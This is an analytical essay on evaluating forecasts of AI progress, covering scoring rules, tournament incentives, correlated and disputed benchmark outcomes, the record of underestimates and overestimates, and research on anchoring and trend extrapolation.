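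Forecasters who know they face a logarithmic score have good reason to avoid probabilities near zero. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournaments for forecasting bots, cites a survey of bots from autumn 2025. Among the winners, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice most strongly linked to success, with a correlation of 0.48. This doesn't prove that capping helped, but it's what we would expect under a logarithmic score.

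### The rules tournaments use

Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses logarithmic scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero. The site's combined forecast scored 0.701 on average and beat zero on about 70% of questions. The average for all continuous questions on Metaculus was 2.17. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.701 means that the forecast gave the true answer about twice the probability density that an even spread would, and 2.17 means nearly nine times.

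Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. The choice of range could also matter, because a wide range makes an even spread of probability easy to beat. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the range ran from 24.5% to 100%. If it had started at 50%, a forecast that put all its probability above 50% would have scored 0.41 lower.

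The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, included questions about dates as far off as 2100. Its organisers could check the near-term questions against what happened. To reward forecasts on the later questions without waiting for the outcomes, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for how closely they predict other participants' forecasts. But under this method, someone with good private reasons to expect very fast AI progress is better off predicting the consensus.

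Neither Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey nor AI Futures Project's announcement gives the scoring formula, but Epoch AI reports that leaderboard scores ran from about −6 to 2. People who answered after OpenAI announced o3 knew more than those who answered earlier, so the organisers published separate rankings. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th out of the 138 who had forecast before o3, according to AI Futures Project. Metaculus handled timing differently on its OSWorld question by setting a "spot scoring time" five days after the question opened.

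### Prizes can reward gambling

Many tournaments score forecasters relative to each other. A Metaculus peer score is the difference between a forecaster's accuracy and everyone else's on the same question, so the average is zero. This comparison doesn't discourage honesty, because a forecaster can't change what the others said, and subtracting their scores doesn't change which forecast is best to submit.

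When only the top few win prizes, however, a forecaster who cares only about winning can do better by reporting an interval that is much too narrow. Suppose a hundred people share the invented forecaster's beliefs and report the honest interval from 50% to 85%, and there's one prize for the best interval score on Cybench. Another honest entrant would tie with them and have about a 1% chance of winning. Reporting 80% to 85% instead gives a much worse expected score, about 180 compared with 53, but it beats the honest interval whenever the outcome is 77.5% or higher, which the forecaster thinks has a 22% chance.

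The same pressure exists when many people win prizes, if the prizes grow faster than the scores. In a Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots, the top bot scored 3,833 in total and won $4,477, while the tenth scored 2,087 and won $1,326. The published figures fit a rule that makes prizes proportional to the square of the total score, so a bot with twice the score gets four times the prize.

Suppose a bot can either secure a total score of 2,000 or gamble on an even chance of 1,000 or 2,800. The gamble lowers its average score to 1,900 but raises the average squared score from 4.0 million to 4.42 million, and with it the expected prize by about a tenth. Entrants in such a contest may therefore submit forecasts that are bolder than their beliefs, which researchers could mistake for overprecision. The temptation to gamble is weaker in a tournament with many questions, because luck matters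 less.

### A hundred forecasters, one outcome

The AI Digest survey collected between 127 and 149 valid intervals for each of its five AI research benchmarks, 684 in all. There were only five outcomes to score them against, one for each benchmark, so the intervals are not 684 separate tests of calibration.

If every respondent had given the same, perfectly calibrated 80% interval for Cybench, coverage would have been 100% with probability 0.8 and 0% otherwise. Respondents actually gave different intervals, so coverage fell between these extremes, but their hits and misses still weren't independent. When the best score turned out to be 82%, everyone whose upper end was below 82% missed together. Recruiting another thousand people would show more precisely what such forecasters believe, but it would add almost no information about whether they are usually right.

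Five outcomes are too few to measure a forecaster's calibration, even if they're independent. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would still miss two or more of the five outcomes about 26% of the time. A forecaster whose intervals contain the outcome half the time would capture at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Distinguishing true coverage of 80% from 70% with reasonable confidence takes more than 60 independent outcomes.

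And the outcomes probably aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite correlated with scores on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five partly reflect a common underlying ability. That correlation is across AI models, while the issue for calibration is whether surprises happen together. A single release can cause several. OpenAI's o3, which caused the jump on FrontierMath, also raised the best known score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%.

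By a standard formula, an average over *m* outcomes that all have correlation *r* with each other is about as informative as an average over *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Five benchmarks are equivalent to about 1.7 independent benchmarks if their correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8. So a survey covering one year can be close to a single test of whether AI progress that year was faster or slower than people expected.

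The measurements often share a source. In a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. A fault in the programme's tasks or statistical method could affect all 52, so they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

Rankings of people are affected too. *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on a Metaculus contest between professional forecasters and bots, warns that comparing more people makes it more likely that luck will misplace one of them. Among 413 people judged on a handful of related questions, the leaders probably include some who always expect fast progress and were judged in a year when progress was fast. A fairer test would follow the same people over several years and treat each question, or even each year, as one observation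 when calculating the margin of error.

### Changing tests and disputed outcomes

All these formulas take the outcome as given, but the final score on a benchmark can be uncertain. Cybench's 82%, for example, covers only 39 of the 40 tasks. On the full set, the same system would have scored 80% if it failed the missing task and 82.5% if it solved it. An 80% interval from 45% to 75% would score 80 in the first case and 105 in the second. An interval from 50% to 80% would contain the first result but miss the second. Because the penalty is ten points for each percentage point outside the interval, small errors in the outcome can change the score a lot when the outcome falls near or beyond the end of an interval.

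OSWorld had bigger problems, because many of its 361 computer tasks depend on live websites or on software that's hard to check automatically. In July 2025 the benchmark's makers, XLANG Lab, published *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, which describes more than 300 fixes. One task relied on a download button that a website had since removed. Another required double spacing in two paragraphs, but its checker rejected some correct answers because of the empty line between them. XLANG Lab replaced the old benchmark with the new version, so a forecaster who answered in December 2024 had predicted scores on a test that changed halfway through the following year.

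Sources disagree about how much the benchmark changed. XLANG Lab says it mostly corrected the programs that check the answers and changed task descriptions only when necessary. Greg Burnham, quoted by Epoch AI, says the July update changed most tasks, that further edits to the instructions followed, and that a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

Traders argued about the consequences on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a play-money prediction market tied to the survey. One trader compared systems that had been tested on both versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and almost 36% on the new one, while an OpenAI system dropped from 36% to about 31%. Because one score rose and the other fell, nobody could convert new scores into old ones by adding a fixed amount.

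Eli Lifland, who was in charge of the survey's resolutions, first said he would use his best estimate of scores on the original version, but scores on the new version ended up counting. Manifold traders also debated whether a system that tries a task ten ways and then picks one has an unfair advantage, since the rules banned using the automatic grader to pick the best attempt.

The recorded outcome also changed, from 66.3% in Epoch AI's original analysis to 72.6% after a correction. This 6.3-point increase reverses the order of these three invented 80% intervals.

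| 80% interval | Interval score at 66.3% | Interval score at 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 70% | 25 | 51 |
| 50% to 80% | 30 | 30 |
| 70% to 90% | 57 | 20 |

The correction also doubled the error of the group's median forecast of 60%, from 6.3 points to 12.6. Traders on Manifold bet on ten-point bands, so the correction affected who was paid by moving the outcome from the 60%–70% band to the 70%–80% band. The appendix to Epoch AI's analysis still gives the outcome as 66.3%, so its OSWorld coverage figure may also be based on the old number.

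The score for a smooth distribution is less sensitive to the exact outcome. In June 2025, the middle half of Metaculus's combined forecast for OSWorld ran from 62.9% to 82.3%, with a median of 72.3%. If the probability is spread evenly within each quarter of that forecast, its logarithmic score relative to a uniform forecast over the allowed range is about 0.70 for an outcome of 66.3% and 0.64 for 72.6%.

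On FrontierMath, different organizations ran the same test for the starting and final figures. OpenAI reported the starting figure of about 24% for o3, and Epoch AI, whose results are often somewhat lower, reported the final figure of 40.7%. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was about 18.7%, so forecasters who added their expected progress to the starting figure began about 5 points too high for the way the question would be resolved.

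The mismatch helped some forecasters and hurt others. A cautious forecaster who expected a gain of 6 to 21 points would have given an 80% interval of 30% to 45%, which contains the outcome and scores 15. Starting from 18.7%, the same forecaster would have narrowly missed the outcome and scored 25. A bolder forecaster who expected a gain of 18 to 33 points would have given 42% to 57% and scored 28, but would have scored 15 with the lower starting figure. An analyst who ignored the mismatch would conclude that the cautious forecaster understood AI progress better.

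The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The estimated maximum score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 depending on the problem, so the ceiling for a set of five could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, compared with 1.82 for all seven. The score also came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 is therefore very close to the published result but may be too low for the best system that existed.

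Sometimes there's no outcome to score. One survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category from its framework in April 2025, and the organisers cancelled the question.

These decisions give a lot of influence to whoever makes them. Lifland chose the scoring method and decided the outcomes, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

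New versions of a measurement can also stretch the scale. Seven AI systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon tests. Costa estimates that a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a 95% confidence range from just over 2 to about 2.6. A forecaster who correctly predicted three doublings on the old scale, or an eightfold increase, could therefore see roughly a twelvefold increase on the new one. The resolution rules need to state in advance which version counts, or how to convert between them.

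## Which way the central forecasts have missed

Despite the disputes over individual scores, enough forecasts have now resolved to test the common claim that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The record fits the claim for several well-known benchmarks, but for other measures of AI progress it is mixed and includes some overestimates. For the claim to hold in general, outcomes should show more progress than the median forecast well over half the time, whoever makes the forecasts and whatever they are about.

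### MATH and MMLU

The best-known underestimates come from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran in mid-2021. Superforecasters at Hypermind, which runs forecasting contests with prizes, predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on several benchmarks by June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from US competitions for the strongest high-school mathematicians, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects on which guessing earns about 25%.

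| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points on MATH, but the actual gain was about 43. They thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence. On MMLU, they expected a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 24.

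Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than theirs. He also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, which suggests that AI researchers as a group would have missed by even more. But this is only his impression, because hardly any other researchers had written down their forecasts.

The contest had two further questions, on recognising actions in video and on classifying images altered to fool the system. Steinhardt reviewed the results a year later and reported that progress on the altered images had been slower than the forecasters expected, a finding that people who cite the contest usually leave out.

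In mid-2022, Steinhardt published new forecasts of his own for July 2023, and did much better. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to lower scores, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Two outcomes can't show that his bias was gone, but the huge misses of the previous year didn't recur. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still underestimated progress on the two benchmarks.

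Many researchers have also said afterward that AI progress surprised them. Planned Obsolescence quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. These recollections are weaker evidence than recorded forecasts, since people who expected the progress have less reason to talk about it.

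### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy's tournament on Metaculus had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. The questions covered the best scores on benchmarks, but also computing hardware, the number of new papers in a field of AI research, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

Prieto checked Metaculus's combined forecasts for bias by calculating the percentile at which each outcome fell, using the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant more progress than expected. The percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if the forecasts were unbiased and calibrated, and would cluster towards the top if forecasters had generally underestimated progress.

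Over all 69 questions, Prieto couldn't distinguish the percentiles from an even spread. The picture changed when he separated the types of question:

- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated progress in computing hardware and the number of papers.
- They slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but by no more than chance could explain.

The gap between benchmarks and the other types was statistically significant, although less clearly so for the economic questions.

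The pooled result depends partly on the mix of questions. Suppose that benchmark outcomes land at the 65th percentile on average and all other outcomes at the 40th. If 40% of a tournament's questions are about benchmarks, the overall average is the 50th percentile, and the forecasters look unbiased. If 80% are about benchmarks, the average rises to the 60th percentile, and the same forecasters appear to underestimate AI progress even though their beliefs haven't changed.

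It is also debatable which questions are about AI progress. Prieto points out that the hardware questions included the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Most of these run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Someone who overestimated these quantities didn't necessarily overestimate what AI systems would be able to do. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence about forecasts made since.

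The overestimates also tended to be large. When the combined forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, outcomes would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Earlier Metaculus results don't suggest that forecasters generally underestimated AI progress either. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. He found no bias in forecasts on the 34 resolved questions from a smaller tournament, which began in late 2019 and included top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts.

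### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The respondents to the AI Digest survey were mostly junior and expected unusually fast progress. Ninety percent thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2040, so this group should have been the least likely to underestimate AI. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results, using figures from Epoch AI. Where OpenAI's o3 changed the starting value during the survey, the later value is in brackets.

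| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.9 |
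| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high by a factor of about 3 |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, but this is only weak evidence that the forecasts were biased low. Even if the outcomes were independent, an unbiased group would see at least four of five land above its median about 19% of the time, and these outcomes weren't independent. Two of the four forecasts were also nearly exact. The FrontierMath forecast missed by 0.7 points, which is two or three problems out of several hundred. That leaves two clear underestimates, Cybench and OSWorld, and one clear overestimate, SWE-bench Verified.

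The accurate FrontierMath forecast came partly from errors that cancelled out. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% below the final score among those who answered before o3, and around 10% above it among those who answered after. Closing the survey a few weeks earlier would therefore have produced a clear underestimate, and opening it a few weeks later would have produced an overestimate.

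A comparison within the group is also evidence against a large general bias. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. If the group had badly underestimated benchmark progress, those with higher forecasts should have scored better. They scored slightly worse, averaging −0.014 against 0.059 for the others, although chance could easily explain a difference that small.

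Among the measures that rose faster than forecast, revenue had the largest error. The survey's starting figure was several months old, but Epoch AI's reconstruction suggests that a current figure would have closed only a small part of the gap. The same forecasters made an even larger proportional error on public concern, where they expected the share to rise roughly fivefold and it rose by about half.

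The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy, the ability of an AI system to act and sustain itself without human help. All three ratings rose. On the forecasters' probabilities, the expected number of increases was about one and a half, and the chance of all three was about 12% if they were independent. This weakly suggests that the forecasts were too low, but a company's decision to change a rating also depends on its policies and how cautious it wants to be.

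The survey's 2026 round can't settle the matter yet, because its questions run to the end of the year.

### A forecast that failed within weeks

LEAP's expert panel is broader than the group of AI Digest respondents, and one of its benchmark forecasts missed by far more. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

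The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It also noted that the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro change over time. GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025, and the same system might do worse on a later set. A lower score later wouldn't make the forecast correct, because the question is about the best score, which can no longer fall below 33%.

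A reader's comment under the institute's post gives a reason to interpret the size of the miss cautiously. The set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant five problems. When the panel was answering, the four leading systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by AI systems from three to five. The median forecast of 14% was about two problems, which would already have doubled the best individual score.

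With so few problems, luck also matters. An AI system that solves 20% of such problems in the long run will solve at least five out of 15 (33%) about 16% of the time. If six such systems each attempt a fresh set, the chance that at least one scores that high is about two in three. Someone who correctly predicted the ability of the leading systems could still forecast a best score that was much too low. One result on 15 problems is therefore weak evidence of how far the experts had misjudged AI's ability, though this doesn't mean GPT-5.2 was merely lucky.

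Underestimates also come to light sooner than overestimates. A forecast of the best score by a deadline is proved too low as soon as a system passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. If a group makes a hundred forecasts for the end of 2030, half too low and half too high, every forecast that has failed by 2027 will be an underestimate. Interim reports will therefore tend to make forecasters look more conservative than they are. The LiveCodeBench Pro miss was real, but any LEAP forecasts of benchmark scores that are too high will take years to show up.

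### Deciding when AI has caught up

Forecasts of when AI will match people have the same early-verdict problem, and the date can depend on what counts as a match. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives an example from forecasting itself. In July 2026, it reports, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, in the sense that the two were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

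"Statistically indistinguishable" is an easier standard to meet than "at least as good". Suppose superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.01 better than an AI system's, with a margin of error of 0.015. The two are statistically indistinguishable, but the humans are probably still ahead. More resolved questions would shrink the margin of error and might make the same gap detectable. A forecaster who predicted the date when AI would actually match superforecasters could therefore look too slow because the test wasn't precise enough to detect the remaining difference.

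The date is different under other standards. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Winning one contest involves some luck, but three AI systems in the top five are harder to explain by luck.

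Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, has long-standing doubts about the test. Half of a system's score on ForecastBench comes from questions that are generated from regularly updated data, and half from questions on public forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which predates the July announcement, makes two main objections:

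- Only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and these were mostly short-term questions and questions about data series.
- Some of the platform questions are really data questions too, such as the price of a commodity on a given day.

Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new political situations with little data. The company and de Neufville have opposing commercial interests in the answer, but the company's point about the resolved questions is easy to accept. AI could match human forecasters on short-term data questions well before it matches them on the questions governments care about. A forecaster who was predicting when AI would match humans on the governments' questions would score poorly if judged by the short-term ones.

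### The milestones of the 2016 survey

Older forecasts allow a fairer check because enough time has passed for milestones to arrive late as well as early. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when a range of milestones, from folding laundry to writing a top-forty song, would become feasible for AI. For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A milestone counted as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it tried.

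An analyst scored 32 of these milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 had happened, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about 9, so their forecasts were nearly right on the total.

The individual milestones show errors in both directions. The median researcher had put eight of the 32 within five and a half years, and four of those had happened. The other four were winning at StarCraft, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, beating people at Angry Birds and folding laundry. Against these four late arrivals, six milestones that the median researcher had placed ten years away had already happened:

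- writing good code in the programming language Python
- transcribing speech in noisy conditions
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- generating video from a photograph
- explaining the moves in a computer game

AI had moved faster than researchers expected in language and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Planned Obsolescence describes the same pattern.

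The analyst also recalculated the researchers' score with all their waiting times made longer or shorter. Their actual forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Multiplying the waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Changing them by a factor of 1.2 in either direction also made the forecasts worse. If the researchers had been underestimating AI progress across the board, shorter waiting times should have improved their score.

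One weakness of this exercise is that the survey asked what a lab *could* do, but the analyst counted only what labs had publicly done. Researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people at Angry Birds within six years. AI did not, but that may just be because no leading lab tried. Counting everything labs could have done would make the researchers look more conservative. Several verdicts were also close and depended on the exact date. The analyst ruled in February that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn a high mark. GPT-4 came out the next month, and Planned Obsolescence counts that milestone as achieved.

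Grace repeated the survey in mid-2022, and this time the errors that soon came to light were all forecasts that put milestones too late. Researchers still expected essay writing and good answers to factual questions to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. These were serious misses, but they were also the only kind visible in 2023, because a forecast that a milestone will arrive by 2027 can't be shown to be too early until 2027.

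### A million forecasts on other subjects

A much larger study suggests that forecasters may lean the other way on technology. In a paper published in PNAS in October 2026, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, spanning ten years and twelve subject areas. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, describes them as contracts that had already resolved, with deadlines from hours to years away.

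Overall, the forecasts were very well calibrated, as Tabarrok reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). But the platforms consistently overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the probability of events in elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report on the study, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

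NEWSru.co.il reports a result for technology as a whole but not for AI separately. Technology is also a small part of the data. Gilead said in Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות* that 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. The excellent overall calibration therefore mostly reflects those two subjects and would barely change if the platforms were badly wrong about AI.

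Even if forecasters clearly overestimated the probability of AI events, that wouldn't contradict the benchmark results. Most event questions have a yes-or-no answer, and many are about whether something striking will happen by a deadline. A group can put its median for a benchmark score too low while giving too much probability to a perfect score. Suppose a group's medians across many benchmarks are on average ten points below the outcomes, and it gives each benchmark a 10% chance of a perfect score when only 2% reach one. The group would appear to underestimate AI in a survey of medians, but to overestimate it in a prediction market limited to perfect scores.

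### Whether the choice of questions creates the pattern

The large underestimates mostly come from hard benchmarks on which AI systems still had low scores, so the organisers' choice of benchmarks may be creating the pattern.

This could happen if the best score on a hypothetical benchmark followed a smooth S-curve and a forecaster predicted each year that the next year's gain would equal the last one.

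| Year | Best score | Forecast made the year before | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | – |
| 2 | 12% | – | – |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 8 points too low |
| 4 | 50% | 42% | 8 points too low |
| 5 | 73% | 73% | none |
| 6 | 88% | 96% | 8 points too high |
| 7 | 95% | 100% (the ceiling) | 5 points too high |

Over the benchmark's whole life, this forecaster's predictions are too low about as often as they are too high. But organisers prefer benchmarks with room for improvement and drop the ones that AI systems have nearly mastered. The forecaster will appear to consistently underestimate AI progress if they ask only about years 3 to 5, and to overestimate it if they ask only about years 5 to 7.

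The resolved forecasts fit this explanation loosely. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU, Cybench and OSWorld, where the best scores all started below 45%. The AI Digest respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score started at 55% and passed 70% before the survey closed. But FrontierMath and RE-Bench also started low, and the forecasts for them were almost exactly right. Seven benchmarks and two groups of forecasters are too few to separate the effect of a low starting score from their other differences.

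Prieto's comparison comes closest to a test with more questions, since the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and he analysed all those that had clearly resolved. The direction of the error depended on the type of question. He put all the benchmarks in one group, so his comparison can't show that new benchmarks are worse than old ones.

Selective reporting may add to the effect. People write about forecasts that failed badly, which is why the MATH forecast became famous. The Metaculus tournament and the AI Digest survey reported successes as well as misses, and in both the errors were smaller or more mixed than the MATH result suggests. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was partly selected, since LEAP's organisers chose the question in advance but singled out its result while nearly all of the panel's other forecasts were still open.

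The underestimates are still real, and they still matter. The Hypermind forecasters knew that MATH was new and that the best score was low, so they could have allowed for a sudden rise. An S-curve explains an eight-point error but not a 37-point one. It also doesn't apply to revenue, which has no ceiling in sight and was still nearly twice the forecast.

Organisers could separate the two explanations by fixing a list of old and new benchmarks and asking for forecasts on each one every year until it is retired. They would need to include some benchmarks where scores had stalled and some where scores were close to the maximum, and to publish every result after the deadline. If the forecasts were still too low on most of the benchmarks, the choice of questions couldn't be the reason.

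## How forecasts are tied to the latest score and the recent trend

When a forecast of AI progress turns out too low, people often say the forecaster stayed too close to the latest score. This can happen in several ways, which need different remedies. Forecasters may start from a number someone has shown them and adjust it too little, which is *anchoring*. They may expect only part of the recent trend to continue, which psychologists call *trend damping*. Or they may expect the trend to continue in full but picture repeated doubling as closer to a straight line, which is *exponential growth bias*.

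Suppose a quantity has doubled every period, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The table shows what forecasters with each habit would predict next.

| Forecaster's method | One period ahead | Two periods | Three periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the doubling from 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Continue the doubling, but from an outdated value of 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Expect 60% of the trend (0.6 doublings per period) | 12.1 | 18.4 | 27.9 |
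| Add 4 each period, like the last increase | 12 | 16 | 20 |

One period ahead, the damped and straight-line forecasts are almost the same, so we can't tell from a single short-range forecast which habit produced it. The two differ more at longer ranges. The forecaster using the outdated value is wrong by a factor of two at every range.

A simple formula describes how much of a trend a forecast includes:

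forecast = last value + *k* × (the change if the trend continued)

If *k* is 1, the forecaster expects the trend to continue exactly. A *k* below 1 is damping, and a *k* above 1 means the forecaster expects progress to speed up. For a quantity that grows by doubling, changes should be counted in doublings, as in the table's third row, where *k* is 0.6. The formula doesn't explain the forecast, since either anchoring or a well-founded expectation of a slowdown could give a *k* of 0.6.

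### Experiments on anchoring

The evidence that people have these habits comes mostly from experiments on other topics. In the most famous one, described in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the difference.

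People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In the same paper, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in reverse order. The right answer is 40,320. Students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards far too little.

Psychologists measure the effect with an *anchoring index*, which is the difference between two groups' median answers divided by the difference between the anchors they saw. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

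A benchmark's latest score gives a lot of information about the next one, unlike the wheel-of-fortune number in the classic anchoring experiment about the United Nations. A closer comparison is *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online experiment in which users of a prediction app saw relevant facts before they answered. Across 13,000 predictions, the average anchoring index was 0.61, and it was similar for people with good and bad records on the app. *Fooling with facts* interprets this as bias from overly influential facts. But people should respond to relevant facts, so the index can't show how much of their response was a mistake. For someone who knows only a benchmark's latest score, an index near 1 could be reasonable.

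Anchoring doesn't appear in every setting. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market Reveals Lack of Anchoring* (2014) reports that interval forecasts in a prediction market didn't show the expected anchoring bias. Traders profit by betting against prices they think are wrong, so they may get more practice than most people at resisting an anchor.

Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, ran a preregistered online experiment with 732 people and found that anchors changed the mean, variance and skewness of their full probability distributions. If this carries over to AI forecasts, showing people the latest score could move their intervals up or down, make them wider or narrower, and make them more or less lopsided.

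### Experiments on trends

In the 1980s and 1990s, Michael Lawrence, Marcus O'Connor and other forecasting researchers asked people to extend series of numbers by eye and compared the results with statistical forecasts. People's forecasts were often too low when a series was rising and too high when it was falling. They seem to have anchored on the last value and adjusted too little for the trend.

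Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers tested that explanation in a 2013 paper. If people always adjusted too little, their forecasts would fall short of every trend. But when a series had a shallow slope or was levelling off, participants forecast too much change, which can't result from adjusting too little.

Harvey and Reimers then considered whether the experiment itself caused this pattern. Participants who see many series may drift towards the average slope, which would lower their forecasts for steep series and raise them for shallow ones. The other series did affect people's forecasts, but the pattern remained in a further experiment where each participant forecast from just one series, so the other series couldn't be the only cause. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people bring expectations from everyday life, where steep trends usually fade.

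On this account, damping is a good habit that fails in unusual cases. Someone who has learned from shop sales and house prices that rapid growth doesn't last will forecast most things sensibly, but will underestimate something that keeps doubling for years.

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate by intuition. In classic experiments published in 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series such as a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate its value several years later by intuition, without calculating. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, so after another five years it would reach about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The error grew with the growth rate. Neither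 having exponential growth explained to them nor daily experience with growth processes improved participants' answers.

Some writers assume this explains AI forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another example of people failing to understand exponential growth, but it doesn't test anyone's forecasts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness" and applies the term to a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers questioned METR's extrapolations.

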